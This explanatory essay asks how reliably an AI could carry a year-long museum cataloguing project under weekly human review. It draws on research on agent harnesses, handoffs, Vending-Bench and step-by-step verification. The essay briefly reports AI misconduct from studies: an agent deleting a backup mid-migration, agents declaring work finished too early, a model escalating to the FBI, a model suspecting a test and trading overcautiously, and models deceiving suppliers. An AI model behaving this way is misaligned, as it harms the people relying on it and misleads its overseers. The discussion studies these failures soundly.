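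A "planning error" here can be as small as choosing the wrong option for a single command when the overall plan was sound. Other cases are closer to what could go wrong at the museum. One user asked for five things about a county's high schools: enrolment, the breakdown of charter schools, test scores, the largest school and the number of schools with high poverty. The agent counted the high-poverty schools and ignored the rest. Another agent, while moving a database, deleted the backup before the data had finished transferring.

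Claude 4 Sonnet succeeded on 96 per cent of the shortest robot tasks, but on only 26, 11 and 4 per cent as the tasks grew longer. Success fell much faster than the difficulty of the separate parts would suggest. If each part succeeded independently 96.3 per cent of the time, a task would need about thirty-six parts for its success rate to fall to 26 per cent, and these tasks had only a handful. Most of the difficulty must have come from combining the parts. The sample was small, so the percentages are rough, but in the other kinds of work success also dropped suddenly once tasks reached a certain length. Seeing the AI plan two weeks well therefore gives a registrar little reason to trust it to plan ten.

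It is less certain when planning goes wrong within an attempt. Wang and colleagues write that planning failures "often arise early" and spread through later actions, but they didn't measure the timing. The model doing the labelling applied their separate label for earlier mistakes that pile up to only 0.1 per cent of the operating-system failures and to none of the others. That could mean mistakes rarely accumulated, or that the model labelled such cases by the planning error that started them.

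The labels are fairly dependable. On a sample of forty failures, agreement between the model and a human expert was 0.84, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement between two experts was 0.61, so even experts disagree about why an agent failed.

These experiments involved far less work than a museum's week. One of the published website attempts ended when it reached a limit of sixty steps, and no person reviewed the work while it was under way. A registrar reviewing the work on Friday would notice that four of her five questions had no answer. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones can handle longer tasks. The experiments are therefore a better guide to the kinds of mistake an AI makes when it holds the plan than to how often it would make them. These mistakes include dropping part of a request and doing things in a harmful order.

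### Moving Bun to another language

A much larger project succeeded in 2026 with a person in charge of the strategy. Developers use Bun to run and package JavaScript code. It was written in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand, and Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, was tired of the crashes and memory leaks this caused. He decided to move it to Rust because Rust's compiler, which turns source code into a working program, rejects many of the mistakes behind them.

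Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the old program had 535,496 lines, excluding comments. He thought a small team would need a year to rewrite it. With a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the rewrite took eleven days. He is not a neutral source, since Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and employs him.

Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate patterns in the Zig code into Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. Claude also made a table of how long each piece of data in the program had to stay in memory. Other copies of Claude checked both documents for faults, and Sumner read both himself. He then tried the method on three files before applying it to all 1,448.

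According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the translation itself took about two days. Two copies of Claude reviewed every line before it went in. They saw only the change they were reviewing and were told to assume it was wrong. They caught some serious bugs, including one that would have made the program release the same piece of memory twice. But Sumner writes that "absolutely none of it worked yet" at the end of this stage.

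He had expected that, because running the compiler was slow and he had told the copies not to do it while they translated. The example still shows that many careful local reviews can establish little about the whole. Every line had passed two reviews, but nobody yet knew whether the lines would work together.

In the later stages, Claude worked on the program as a whole. It fixed the compiler errors, got Bun's main commands to run, and then worked through Bun's existing tests until they passed. Sumner describes a test suite with a million assertions, each checking that the program does some particular thing. The team had written the suite in TypeScript, and it checks what Bun does when it runs, so it worked just as well on the Rust version. By July the new version seemed to be in wide use. Willison (2026), a programmer, looked inside his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and found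 the names of 563 Rust source files from Bun. He concluded that the Rust version was running on millions of devices.

Sumner wanted the move to Rust to reduce crashes, and passing those tests, even with a million checks, could not show that it had. The team had already been running the suite on every change to the Zig version, and memory bugs still got through. The tests can establish that the new Bun behaves like the old one, at least in the respects they cover. For fewer crashes, Sumner relies on Rust's compiler, whose guarantees cover only code that stays within the language's safe rules. He put off reducing the amount of code outside those rules until after the first release.

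The ready-made test probably still explains much of the success. Sumner could leave the whole in pieces for days because he knew he could find the faults afterwards. Work without such a test has gone less well, as METR's staff found with the AI-designed evaluations, which had no comparable set of checks for whether they were worth having.

But Bun had other advantages too. The old program provided a way to divide the work as well as a way to test it. Each Zig file became one Rust file, and the boundaries between files had already worked in a real product. The goal also stayed the same throughout. Sumner monitored the work for most of the eleven days, and when he found a fault, he changed the instructions that had produced it instead of correcting the code by hand. The case can't show how much of the result came from the tests and how much from the inherited design or from Sumner.

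The museum's project is partly like this. When the AI moves records out of the old database, the registrar can check at any time that each one arrived once, with every field intact. The old database doesn't provide a test of whether visitors will find what they are looking for, but she could write one in January from questions visitors have asked and the records that should answer them. After week 20 she would have to revise the test along with the plan, adding questions from the other museum's visitors.

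### Whether companies are a fair warning

Some critics think that splitting up difficult thinking fails for reasons that no choice of test or planner would fix. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, made this case against proposals like factored cognition in 2022, though he called his argument one-sided and harsher than his considered view.

Wentworth argues that large organisations divide up problems badly, even though most people in them are honestly trying to help, because good coordination and clear interfaces are scarce. For example, a business owner who needs a contract may know little about law, while her lawyer has only a rough idea of what she wants. Wentworth expects their contract to be worse than one written by an owner who is also an expert in contracts. Businesses have had strong reasons to close this gap for centuries, but he sees no general method for doing so. He also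 points to Ought's relay experiment, in which people passed puzzles from one to the next and spent most of their effort catching up on earlier work.

Wei Dai, another writer on alignment, replied that human institutions have two handicaps that copies of a single worker would not share. People have different interests, even when they mean well, and they are expensive, so an organisation can't keep adding coordinators until the problem goes away. Economists explain large firms, monopolies and much of the waste in organisations by assuming that the participants want different things. Dai argued that most of the inefficiencies in their models would disappear without that assumption. He was also sceptical of these proposals, but he thought Wentworth had generalised too confidently from companies to machines.

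Wentworth answered that sharing a goal doesn't give people the same information. He had worked at start-ups of about twenty people who mostly wanted the same thing, and they still had plenty of coordination problems. Another participant described a shared house during the Covid pandemic, where the housemates trusted one another completely but spent hours each week negotiating what each of them could do. They solved the problem by letting anyone do anything, provided they paid the house a dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of infection they brought home. Each person could then tell from the price how much risk a walk or a meal would impose on the others.

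Bun offers a small test of this disagreement, because its translators were copies of one model working on one task. Within about two minutes of starting on the full set of files, they were interfering with one another. One translator set aside unfinished changes in the shared store of code, another brought them back, and a third command wiped out uncommitted work. This happened without any conflict of interest, which supports Wentworth. Sumner quickly remedied the problem, though. He had Claude add a rule against such commands to every worker's instructions, split the work between four separate copies of the code, and ran sixteen workers on each. In the debate with Wentworth, Rohin Shah had argued that if every worker is the same model, developers have to work out a good procedure only once, whereas a company has to teach it to each employee. Wentworth accepted this, but thought that anyone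 relying on it ought to test it.

A chain run by one AI avoids some of these difficulties. Only one worker is active at a time, so no one can overwrite another's unfinished changes, and a week is long enough to understand a fair amount of the project. The AI in week 30 also has no reason to compete with the AI in week 6 the way departments do. But it may know much less than its predecessor did about why the records look as they do, and in that respect Wentworth's argument still applies, regardless of the workers' motives.

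His argument applies most directly to the registrar and the AI, who are like the business owner and the lawyer. Running more copies of the AI does not combine her knowledge of the museum with its knowledge of the programs. An engineer in the debate explained why this matters on design teams. Sometimes the best solution to a laser problem was a different algorithm, and a chip problem might disappear once somebody realised that the team had slightly misunderstood the customer's requirement. At the museum, the best way to fix a poor search page may be to change how the AI transcribes cards, but the AI may never suggest this if the registrar's instruction for the week mentions only the search page.

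Dai's reply is strongest where the weeks share a goal, which depends partly on how developers train the system. Under short-sighted training, the AI isn't rewarded in week 12 for making week 30 easier. Each week then has its own goal, much as departments do when a company judges each one only on its own figures.

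## Passing the work from one week to the next

Even if the catalogue's goal stays the same every week, the AI in week 30 has only the written records from earlier weeks to work from. To continue the work well, it needs to have the current state of the work, the reasons for earlier choices, a record of what failed and the aim of the whole project. The museum can lose any of these even in a week when the AI does everything the registrar asks.

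Suppose in week 11 the AI enters 4,000 textile records but leaves the maker's name blank in 300 of them, because a conservator has borrowed the cards. The registrar knows this and rightly approves the week's work. If the handoff reads "textiles finished", the AI will never go back for the 300 names.

The reasons for a decision are lost more easily than its results. In week 6 the AI stores dates as text because some cards have entries such as "before the fire". In week 19 it finds text where it expects numbers and converts the whole column. This erases every date that isn't a number, but anyone who doesn't know why the dates were stored as text would call it an improvement.

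A failed attempt may leave no trace. In week 9 the AI spends two days trying to read the handwritten registers, finds the ink too faded and works from the typed cards instead. On Friday the registrar sees only a good batch of records. In week 23 the AI, with no record of the failure, spends another two days trying to read the same registers.

The aim loses detail more slowly. "A catalogue that the public can search and the staff can maintain" becomes "finish the catalogue" and later "clear the remaining boxes", though each version is a fair summary of the one before. A year of fifty-two weeks has fifty-one handoffs. If the AI rewrites the notes each time, and any given fact has a 95 per cent chance of surviving each rewrite, its chance of lasting the year is 7 per cent. Even at 99 per cent per rewrite, it is 60 per cent. This assumes that the AI can copy only from the latest version. A file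 that nobody rewrites loses nothing, so the museum should keep its aim and its main decisions in one, separate from the running notes.

### Programming in ten-minute turns

Ought took handoffs to an extreme in its relay experiment, which explored the factored cognition hypothesis. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, suggested the game, and Ben Goldhaber ran it from September to November 2018 with help from Owain Evans. The players worked on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of problems that require both mathematics and programming. One puzzle is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers.

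Each player had ten minutes to write notes in a shared document and code in a shared editor. Then a new player, who had seen none of the earlier work, took over both. The chain ended when somebody found the right answer, which the website could confirm automatically.

A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for one of these problems. The 103 volunteers started 40 problems, and on 25 of them the chain grew beyond five people. They worked for 48 hours in total and solved four. (An earlier count by Ought had 98 users, 281 turns and 47 hours, with the same four solutions.)

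The relay solved only four of forty problems, but 48 hours allowed an average of just 72 minutes for each. Some players would have needed longer than that even working alone, so many chains may have stopped too early. Ought noted that some participants could not have solved the problems under any arrangement. Goldhaber and Evans did not rigorously compare the relay with solo work. They concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than solo work on problems like these, and thought that practice might improve it.

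In the longest chain, 41 players spent a total of nearly seven hours on a problem about numbers that contain every digit. Their program recorded which digits a number had used so far, but one line wrongly marked the first digit as unused, and that line was still there when the last player took over. To find the error, a player would have had to understand both the problem and the program, which is hard to do in ten minutes. Goldhaber and Evans thought the error probably contributed to the chain's failure. At the museum, a flaw in an import program from week 3 could last just as long, because the task in each later week is to use the program, not to reread it.

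Good notes seemed to help. One player recalled opening a ten-page document that had no clear next step, and sometimes needing the full ten minutes to read the problem and what others had tried. That player made the most progress when the notes described a specific task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, that somebody could do without understanding the full problem. Players began using bracketed labels and strikethrough to show their successors what to skip, and some spent their turns tidying the notes. Ought also found it useful to write tests for parts of a problem and to mark which tasks were ready to start.

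Players needed several attempts to get a feel for the game. At first they tried to get as far as possible in their own ten minutes. Later they learned to make a small contribution and leave the problem in better shape for the next person. This is the difference between a week's own output and its effect on long-run value. The players had to learn it even though they all wanted the same answer.

A forty-hour week is 240 times as long as a ten-minute relay turn, so catching up takes a far smaller share of it. Reading that would fill a whole turn takes less than half of one per cent of the week. When Shlegeris proposed the game, he guessed that ten-second turns would be impossible and two-week turns quite a bit easier. But over a year the notes keep growing. If each week adds ten minutes of reading, a person starting week 52 has eight and a half hours to get through, and catching up takes 221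 hours over the year, or about five and a half working weeks. An AI reads much faster, but it can take in only a limited amount at once.

### Notes for an AI that starts afresh

That limit is the model's *context window*, the amount of text it can work from at one time. A long job doesn't fit in the window, so developers divide it into sessions, each of which starts with no memory of the last. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares this to a software project staffed by engineers working in shifts, who arrive knowing nothing about the previous shift. A larger window doesn't entirely solve the problem, because models may become less precise as the text gets longer. Anthropic therefore recommends limiting what goes in the window to the smallest set of useful material.

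Anthropic's remedy was a better *harness*, the software around a model that controls what it reads, which tools it can use and when it starts and stops. In the first session, an agent turns a request such as "build a copy of Slack" into a set of files. The files include a script that starts the program, a progress file, a store of saved versions and a list of features marked as passing or failing their tests. In each later session, an agent reads the files, works on one feature and updates the record.

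The feature list had more than 200 entries, according to *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, Seven Mental's summary of the post. The list guards against two failures. Some agents had tried to build everything at once and run out of context halfway through, so the agent in the next session had to guess what the half-finished code was for. Later agents had seen how much already worked and declared the project finished too early. JR Academy, a training provider, adds a short test at the start of every session so that the agent doesn't build on something already broken.

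| What a new session lacks | What the harness provides | What the museum could use |
|---|---|---|
| The state of the work | Progress file, saved versions and a short opening test | A list of unfinished records, which the AI checks against the database each Monday |
| The work still to do | Feature list, with one feature per session | A list of searches that the catalogue must be able to answer |
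| Proof that a finished part works | Tests that use the program as a customer would | The registrar's own trial searches |
| Reasons and failed attempts | Whatever earlier sessions chose to write down | A log of decisions and dead ends |

The last row is the weakest, because the harness can make an agent write notes but can't ensure that they include the fact somebody will need. A test can sometimes replace the note. If the AI writes a test in week 6 that checks whether "before the fire" is still in the date column, the conversion in week 19 will fail the test, even if nobody remembers the reason.

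The feature list also helps to preserve the aim. According to a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), Anthropic's engineers kept the list in JSON, a strict data format, because their models were less likely to overwrite it. New instructions can also displace an aim, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its earlier models sometimes mistook a message sent during a task for a new goal. But the list only records how someone interpreted the aim on the first day, and the museum's list would need revising after the merger.

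Anthropic's newer harness, which InfoQ (2026) covered in April 2026, had one agent to plan, one to build and one to test. The engineer who designed it told the planner to leave out technical detail, because a mistake in that detail would carry through to all the later work. Before each stretch of work, the builder and the tester agreed in writing on what would count as finished. Anthropic reports that they settled on 27 criteria for one stretch.

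The engineer tried the harness on a request for a video game maker. A single agent without the harness built a version in which the game's characters appeared on screen but didn't respond to the controls. The three agents built a version with a playable game, though it cost more than twenty times as much. This was a single request, and the harness added planning and testing as well as written handoffs, so the comparison can't show how much the handoffs contributed.

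Whether a fresh start helps depends on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as it approached what it took to be the end of its context window. Replacing the earlier conversation with a summary didn't stop this, but starting a new session from a written handoff did. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly didn't wrap up early, so the engineer let it work through the whole build in one session, with automatic summaries to free up space. With Opus 4.6, the engineer also stopped dividing the build into stretches. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* warns that assumptions built into a harness can become outdated as models improve.

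Those builds took hours, but a year-long project may outlast the model, since the museum's supplier could switch to a newer one in July. The new model might need less help to stay on course, but the files would still be its only source of information about the registers and the fire.

Some of the note-taking has since become automatic. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026) describes a feature called dreaming, which Anthropic announced in May 2026. Agents go over past sessions and store memories that may be useful later. In Anthropic's words, an agent doing this must "decide what’s worth remembering before it knows what’s next". For example, nothing in week 6 suggests that anyone will later want to tidy up the dates.

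### A simulated business

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) provides evidence on a timescale closer to a year. It used a simulation to test whether language models could run a vending machine, a job in which each task is simple but depends on earlier ones. Backlund and Petersson founded Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems on running businesses.

The model starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It finds wholesalers, orders goods by email, waits a few days for delivery, instructs a second agent to stock the machine and sets the prices. Another language model writes the suppliers' replies, and a formula calculates how much customers buy based on the price, the weather and the day of the week. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages, but ends early if the model fails to pay the fee for ten days in a row. The model can see only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, or about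 22,000 words, but it can store as many notes as it likes.

Over five runs, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average net worth of $2,218. The one person who tried the task, working for five hours, finished with $844. But Sonnet's worst run ended at $476 with no sales, and every model had runs that went badly wrong.

They usually went wrong because of a small mistake about a delivery. An email gave the expected date, and when that day came the model assumed the goods were already there, although they might not arrive until later in the day. Its instruction to stock the machine then failed. Instead of checking again that afternoon, it looked for a bigger problem. In its shortest run, Sonnet decided the business had failed, announced that it was closing, then noticed that the daily fee was still leaving the account and reported this to the FBI as a crime. OpenAI's o3-mini made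 the same mistake about a delivery. Later in that run, for about 1,300 messages, it wrote out its commands as ordinary sentences instead of issuing them.

Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered in one run after it found, from the date on an old email, that it had tried to stock the goods before they arrived. Most runs that derailed didn't recover. Checking the storeroom again first would have exposed the error, much as the short test at the start of a coding session exposes a broken program.

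Backlund and Petersson also asked whether the failures came from a full memory. Across nine models, the average day when the 30,000-token memory filled up correlated only weakly (0.167) with the average day when sales stopped. Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its memory was full, while Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped selling 24 days before its memory filled up. Backlund and Petersson concluded that the growing length of the input could not alone explain the failures.

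The conclusion is reasonable, but that correlation gives it little support. Gemini 2.0 Pro filled its memory unusually late, on day 111, and without it the correlation rises to 0.81. The higher figure isn't reliable evidence for the opposite view either, because a model that lets many days pass between messages will tend to both fill its memory later and stop selling later, even if neither causes the other. And once a model's memory is full, its oldest messages start to drop out, so a model that fails after that point may have failed because it forgot something.

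Backlund and Petersson tested this directly by running GPT-4o mini with memories of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens. It did worse with more memory, which suggests that lost messages were not the main problem. The evidence is weak, because there were only five runs at each size and the results varied widely.

Having notes was not enough, either. Sonnet wrote long summaries of each day's business but never looked them up, though Backlund and Petersson suggest that writing them may have helped it reason. Anthropic's harness avoids this failure by making each session begin by reading the files.

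### From collapse to caution

The successor, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, runs for a full simulated year and scores only the final bank balance. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, says the added difficulties include dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, the model has up to 69,000 tokens of context and tools for notes and reminders.

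Scores are now much higher. In September, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gave these averages:

| Model | Final balance | Multiple of the $500 it started with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 22 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 18 |

Andon Labs reports a margin of $1,074 either way on Astra's average. If even one run had ended near zero, the margin would have been over $3,000, so the best model no longer seems to have the collapses that ruined runs in 2025. But Epoch AI cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year, roughly four times Astra's result, though nobody has shown that a person would manage it.

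*AutoVend* (2026), a newer benchmark of the same kind, points out that a final balance gives little indication of what went wrong. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, came twelfth in November. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news item, relays Andon Labs' account that the model recognised the test and remembered the paper about it. All year, it suspected that failed suppliers and complaining customers were traps. It was partly correct, since the test does include dishonest suppliers. But it placed only small orders, so it never got wholesale prices, and it bargained weakly. The model was coherent in that it acted on the same belief all year, but it lost money by doing so.

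Notes can also carry bad conduct forward. Andon Labs found that all three models it had newly tested deceived suppliers. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, Opus 5.5 made up price histories, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Once such a practice is in the files, a later session may follow it as an established rule.

A simulated year leaves out much of a real one. The original runs took five to ten hours of real time, and the goal of making money never changed, so the models faced nothing like the museum's merger. Andon Labs also has AIs invent and run real businesses in *Make Me a Million-Bench*. By early December 2026, one called Santa Picked Up had made four sales and lost $177, and Same Day Funeral Programs had made two and lost $503. Those businesses also had to find something people wanted to buy, so their losses can't be attributed to poor handoffs.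 But the losses are a reason not to treat a simulated balance as a forecast of what a model would earn from real customers.

The simulated businesses also had no reviewer. A registrar who checked in every Friday would probably have needed only days to stop the run that ended with the FBI, because the machine wasn't selling anything. Fable 5.2 would have been harder to catch, since a small order can look like ordinary caution on any one Friday.

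## Which errors a weekly review catches

How much weekly review improves a year's work depends on how many of the AI's errors are easy to notice at the review, as when a vending machine has had no sales.

### The odds over fifty-two weeks

Call an error fatal if it ruins the catalogue unless somebody repairs it. Suppose the AI gets through 98 per cent of weeks without one, and a bad week makes the next no more likely to be bad. Its chance of getting through the year is

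0.98⁵² ≈ 0.35

If the registrar catches and repairs nine in ten of these errors on the Friday they appear, a fatal error survives in only 0.2 per cent of weeks, and the chance rises to

0.998⁵² ≈ 0.90

In general, the chance that no fatal error survives the year is (1 − f × m)⁵², where f is the share of weeks in which the AI makes a fatal error and m is the share of those errors that the registrar misses. Halving m therefore helps as much as halving f. The table gives values for this chance.

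| Weeks with a fatal error | No review | She catches half | She catches nine in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 12% | 35% | 81% |
| 2% | 35% | 59% | 90% |
| 1% | 59% | 77% | 95% |

The limit of 104e on the year's losses applied to small misjudgements that add up, whereas here one error is enough for failure. That overstates the risk for much of the museum's work, because an error she misses in March may come to light in April, while it can still be fixed. But the formula also understates the risk by assuming that she can fix whatever she catches. METR found that GPT-5 failed some tasks on every attempt, so sending the work back may not help.

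The formula also treats misses as random. If they were, a second reviewer who caught nine in ten of the remaining errors would raise the year's chance of success to 99 per cent. But suppose the registrar can't read code, so she catches every fatal error in the records and none in the import programs. She catches nine in ten overall only if nine in ten are in the records. If half of this year's fatal errors are in the programs, her catch rate is 50 per cent and the year's chance of success drops to 59 per cent. A second registrar with the same training would miss the same errors, and so would the first if she reviewed the same programs again each week.

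### A million moves without an error

The most impressive result for checking work in small steps comes from the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. A player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as needed. Only one disk may move at a time, and a larger disk may never sit on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 20 disks takes 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1). In earlier tests, leading language models that tried to write out a whole solution usually managed five or six disks but failed almost completely with more.

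Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, gave each move to a separate call to a model. The call received the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. It returned the next move and the resulting position, which their program passed to the next call. For each move, the program kept asking until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. In the worst case, where all the wrong answers agree with one another, the right answer wins with probability

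1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

where p is the chance that a single answer is right and k is the required lead.

The model was OpenAI's small, cheap GPT-4.1 mini, which made an error roughly once in a thousand moves. Without voting, it would probably have failed within the first few thousand. At an error rate of exactly one in a thousand, the formula gives a 35 per cent chance of completing the puzzle if each move must win by two votes, and a 99.9 per cent chance if each must win by three. When Meyerson and colleagues ran the full puzzle, every move was correct. The required lead grows very slowly with the puzzle's length, so a puzzle a thousand times as long would need a lead of only one more vote.

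Small steps also make voting affordable. The program counted two answers as agreeing only if they matched exactly, and long answers rarely do. Under the paper's formulas, the expected cost rises exponentially with the number of moves in each call.

Voting can't remove an error that most of the answers share. In two trial runs over the same 10,000 moves, the model never got the same move wrong twice. In the full puzzle, though, a few moves had much higher error rates than the rest for no apparent reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues reduced shared errors by discarding any answer that was very long or in the wrong format. These answers were more often wrong, and repairing their format, as the team had done at first, let more shared errors into the vote.

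They supplied the strategy to test whether models can follow a plan, separately from whether they can devise one. Given the strategy and the position, each move has one right answer, so a reviewer can judge move 12 without seeing move 900,000. The position also contains everything the next call needs, so there are no reasons or failed attempts to lose in a handoff.

Transcribing typed cards is similar. Three copies of the AI could read each card, and the registrar could spend her Friday on the cards where they disagreed. A vote might not catch a bad choice of data format in week 2, because all three copies might prefer the quick format for the same plausible reason. Meyerson and colleagues assume that no wrong answer is more likely than the right one, and they leave open which important problems people can divide into steps that meet this condition. In early trials, they also had agents vote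 on how to divide a problem, with promising results on multiplying large numbers, though a calculator can confirm the right answer to those problems.

### How one error leads to another

A small improvement in each step can lengthen the feasible task a great deal. If every step succeeds with probability p and one error ends the attempt, the number of steps a system can complete with probability s is

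H = ln(s) / ln(p)

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that progress on short tests can look slow while the length of feasible tasks grows quickly. For an even chance of success, 98 per cent accuracy per step allows about 34 steps, 99 per cent allows 69, and 99.5 per cent allows 138. Each doubling in length requires a smaller gain in accuracy than the last. If each week counts as one step, a year requires 98.7 per cent accuracy for an even chance of success and 99.8 per cent for a 90 per cent chance. A registrar who repairs errors raises weekly accuracy, as a better model would.

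Sinha and colleagues then tested whether accuracy stays constant over a long task. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each with a number attached, and a running total starting at zero. At every turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to the total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best of the smaller models was more likely than not to have made an error within 15 turns. A model with a constant accuracy of 99 per cent per turn would have taken about 69 turns to reach that point.

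Part of the decline came from the conversation getting longer. To test whether the models' own errors also contributed, the researchers rewrote the earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong. The models were less accurate at turn 100 when the history contained more errors. Using larger models reduced the effect of length but not the effect of errors. One explanation is that a language model learns to continue a text in the way it began, so a history full of wrong answers makes another wrong answer more likely.

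Models trained to reason before answering didn't have this problem. In Alibaba's Qwen3 family, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed steady even when every earlier answer was wrong. Deleting the history helped models that didn't reason. An AI that starts each week without the previous week's history gets a similar benefit, unless the files it reads at the start of the week contain the faulty work.

Even so, a reasoning model can add the right number to a total that is already wrong. Sinha and colleagues scored each turn by whether the model had updated the total correctly, even if the starting total was wrong. The registrar often judges each week's work in the same way. In week 5 the AI can do excellent work in a bad format, and she would be right to approve it, but that wouldn't show that the catalogue is in good order.

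### Why step-by-step checking suits proofs

A mathematical proof doesn't have this gap between the steps and the whole. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) includes the example of proving that A implies "B implies A". One assumes A and then assumes B. A is still true, so B implies A. Each line follows from earlier lines by a known rule, so a reader who finds every line valid has checked the whole proof. The proof might still be clumsy or its result uninteresting, but its conclusion follows.

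*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), by Uesato and colleagues, compared judging steps with judging answers in mathematics. Feedback on final answers was enough to get low error rates in the answers, and needed fewer human labels. Feedback on the steps, or something close to it, helped to get sound working as well. As a rule of thumb, the paper recommended judging outcomes when a reliable and complete test of them exists, and judging the process otherwise. In March, the museum can't fully test how well its catalogue will work in December, which favours judging steps if the registrar can judge them well.

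Six months later, Lightman and colleagues reported a clearer advantage for feedback on steps in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). In one experiment, they trained reward models, which score a piece of work, on identical sets of solutions and varied only the kind of feedback. A large reward model supplied the step feedback in place of people. With 1 to 200 solutions per problem, feedback on steps did significantly better than feedback on whole solutions. They noted that checking only the final answer looks especially bad on their problems, because a solution can often reach the right number by wrong reasoning. Feedback on steps was also better than having the large model judge whole solutions, which avoids much of that problem.

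The model that scores steps in this research is given the question and the working so far, as *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) describes. Like the registrar on a Friday, it has no access to what comes next. A line of algebra can be valid and still lead nowhere, and *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) points out that such a score might overlook what an unfinished solution implies for the rest of the work.

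Later researchers moved towards scoring steps by the results they lead to. Step labels from people are expensive, so several groups described in *Enhancing Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs by Stepwise Correction* (2024) produced labels automatically by random sampling. Typically, a model finishes the solution many times from a given step, and the step's label is the share of attempts that reach the right answer. This share estimates the step's long-run value. The method works for school problems because a model can finish one a hundred times in minutes, but nobody can rerun the museum's year from week 5 to score that week's work.

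Stepwise correction is closer to the registrar's Friday reviews, because the model finds and revises the wrong steps in a solution instead of choosing among finished solutions. But *Step-Wise Formal Verification* cites a finding that existing step-scoring models typically fail on math problems harder than the standard sets they were built around.

Outside mathematics, it is unclear even what counts as a correct step. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) says that for agents, the correctness of a single action has to be estimated from what eventually happens. It proposes replacing some of these judgements with automatic checks, such as whether the output of each part of a program has the type its designer declared. A computer can check every output this way. At the museum, it could check that every record has a number and that every date field contains a date, but not that the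 number will survive a merger.

### Errors that look fine on Friday

The museum's errors differ in what somebody would have to see to recognise them.

| When an error becomes visible | Example | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| At once | The AI types 1875 from a card that reads 1785 | The card |
| Beside other weeks' work | Week 10 and week 16 each make a record of the same teapot, from two different cards | Both batches together |
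| Only later | In week 8 the AI shrinks the scans to save space and deletes the originals; in week 30 a curator needs the faint pencil notes in the margins | The curator's request |

Whether a weekly review catches an error depends partly on what the reviewer knows. A registrar who knew about the pencil notes could have objected in week 8. Even an expert registrar could not have predicted the merger, so it would be unfair to call the original numbering an error because of it.

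Suppose that 60 per cent of fatal errors are visible immediately, 20 per cent are visible only when a batch is compared with other weeks' work, and 20 per cent become visible only later. These shares are invented, since nobody has measured them for a project of this kind. If the AI makes a fatal error in 2 per cent of weeks and the registrar catches only those that are visible immediately, the project has a 66 per cent chance of getting through the year without an uncaught fatal error. Comparing each batch with earlier ones could raise that to 81 per cent. More careful proofreading would not raise it, because she already catches every error that proofreading can reveal.

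Ought (2020) tested what people miss when they see one piece of an argument at a time. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was very probably true or very probably false. The expert then built an argument for the claim from smaller claims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw only one step of the argument, without the review, and estimated how likely that step's claim was to be true. An argument passed only if every step passed.

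The analysis covered 49 arguments, 25 of them for false claims. Under the most favourable scoring rule, the judges accepted only one false claim, but they also rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. However, Ought chose that rule after seeing the results, and the judges disagreed so widely that other rules gave much worse results, with nine false claims accepted under one of them.

In eight of those nine cases, judges didn't notice that necessary evidence was missing. For example, one claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The smaller claims mentioned the politics, the ban and the reviewer's pleasure that the film was spreading, but none established that the political statement was what pleased him. He was actually pleased by the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert could object only by quoting the review,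 so they couldn't point to something missing from it.

A registrar who pulls fifty new records to compare with their cards faces the same difficulty, since she can't pull a record that the AI never made. Comparing the number of cards in the drawer with the number of records would show her that some records were missing. She has advantages over Ought's judges, who didn't know the review and couldn't look anything up. But the judges had only one step or a few steps to consider, and they still didn't catch the missing evidence.

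### Failures that leave no sign at the end

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for errors in 2,518 runs in which AI agents repaired software, completed command-line tasks or analysed biological data. Runs averaged between 10 and 33 steps, depending on the kind of work, and the longest had 200. Two people independently looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third settled their disagreements.

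A step counted as a mistake if it was a decision that changed something, was wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time, and led away from any route to a solution. So a good enough reviewer could in principle have objected to each mistake when it happened. The people who marked the mistakes had an easier job because they could read the rest of the run.
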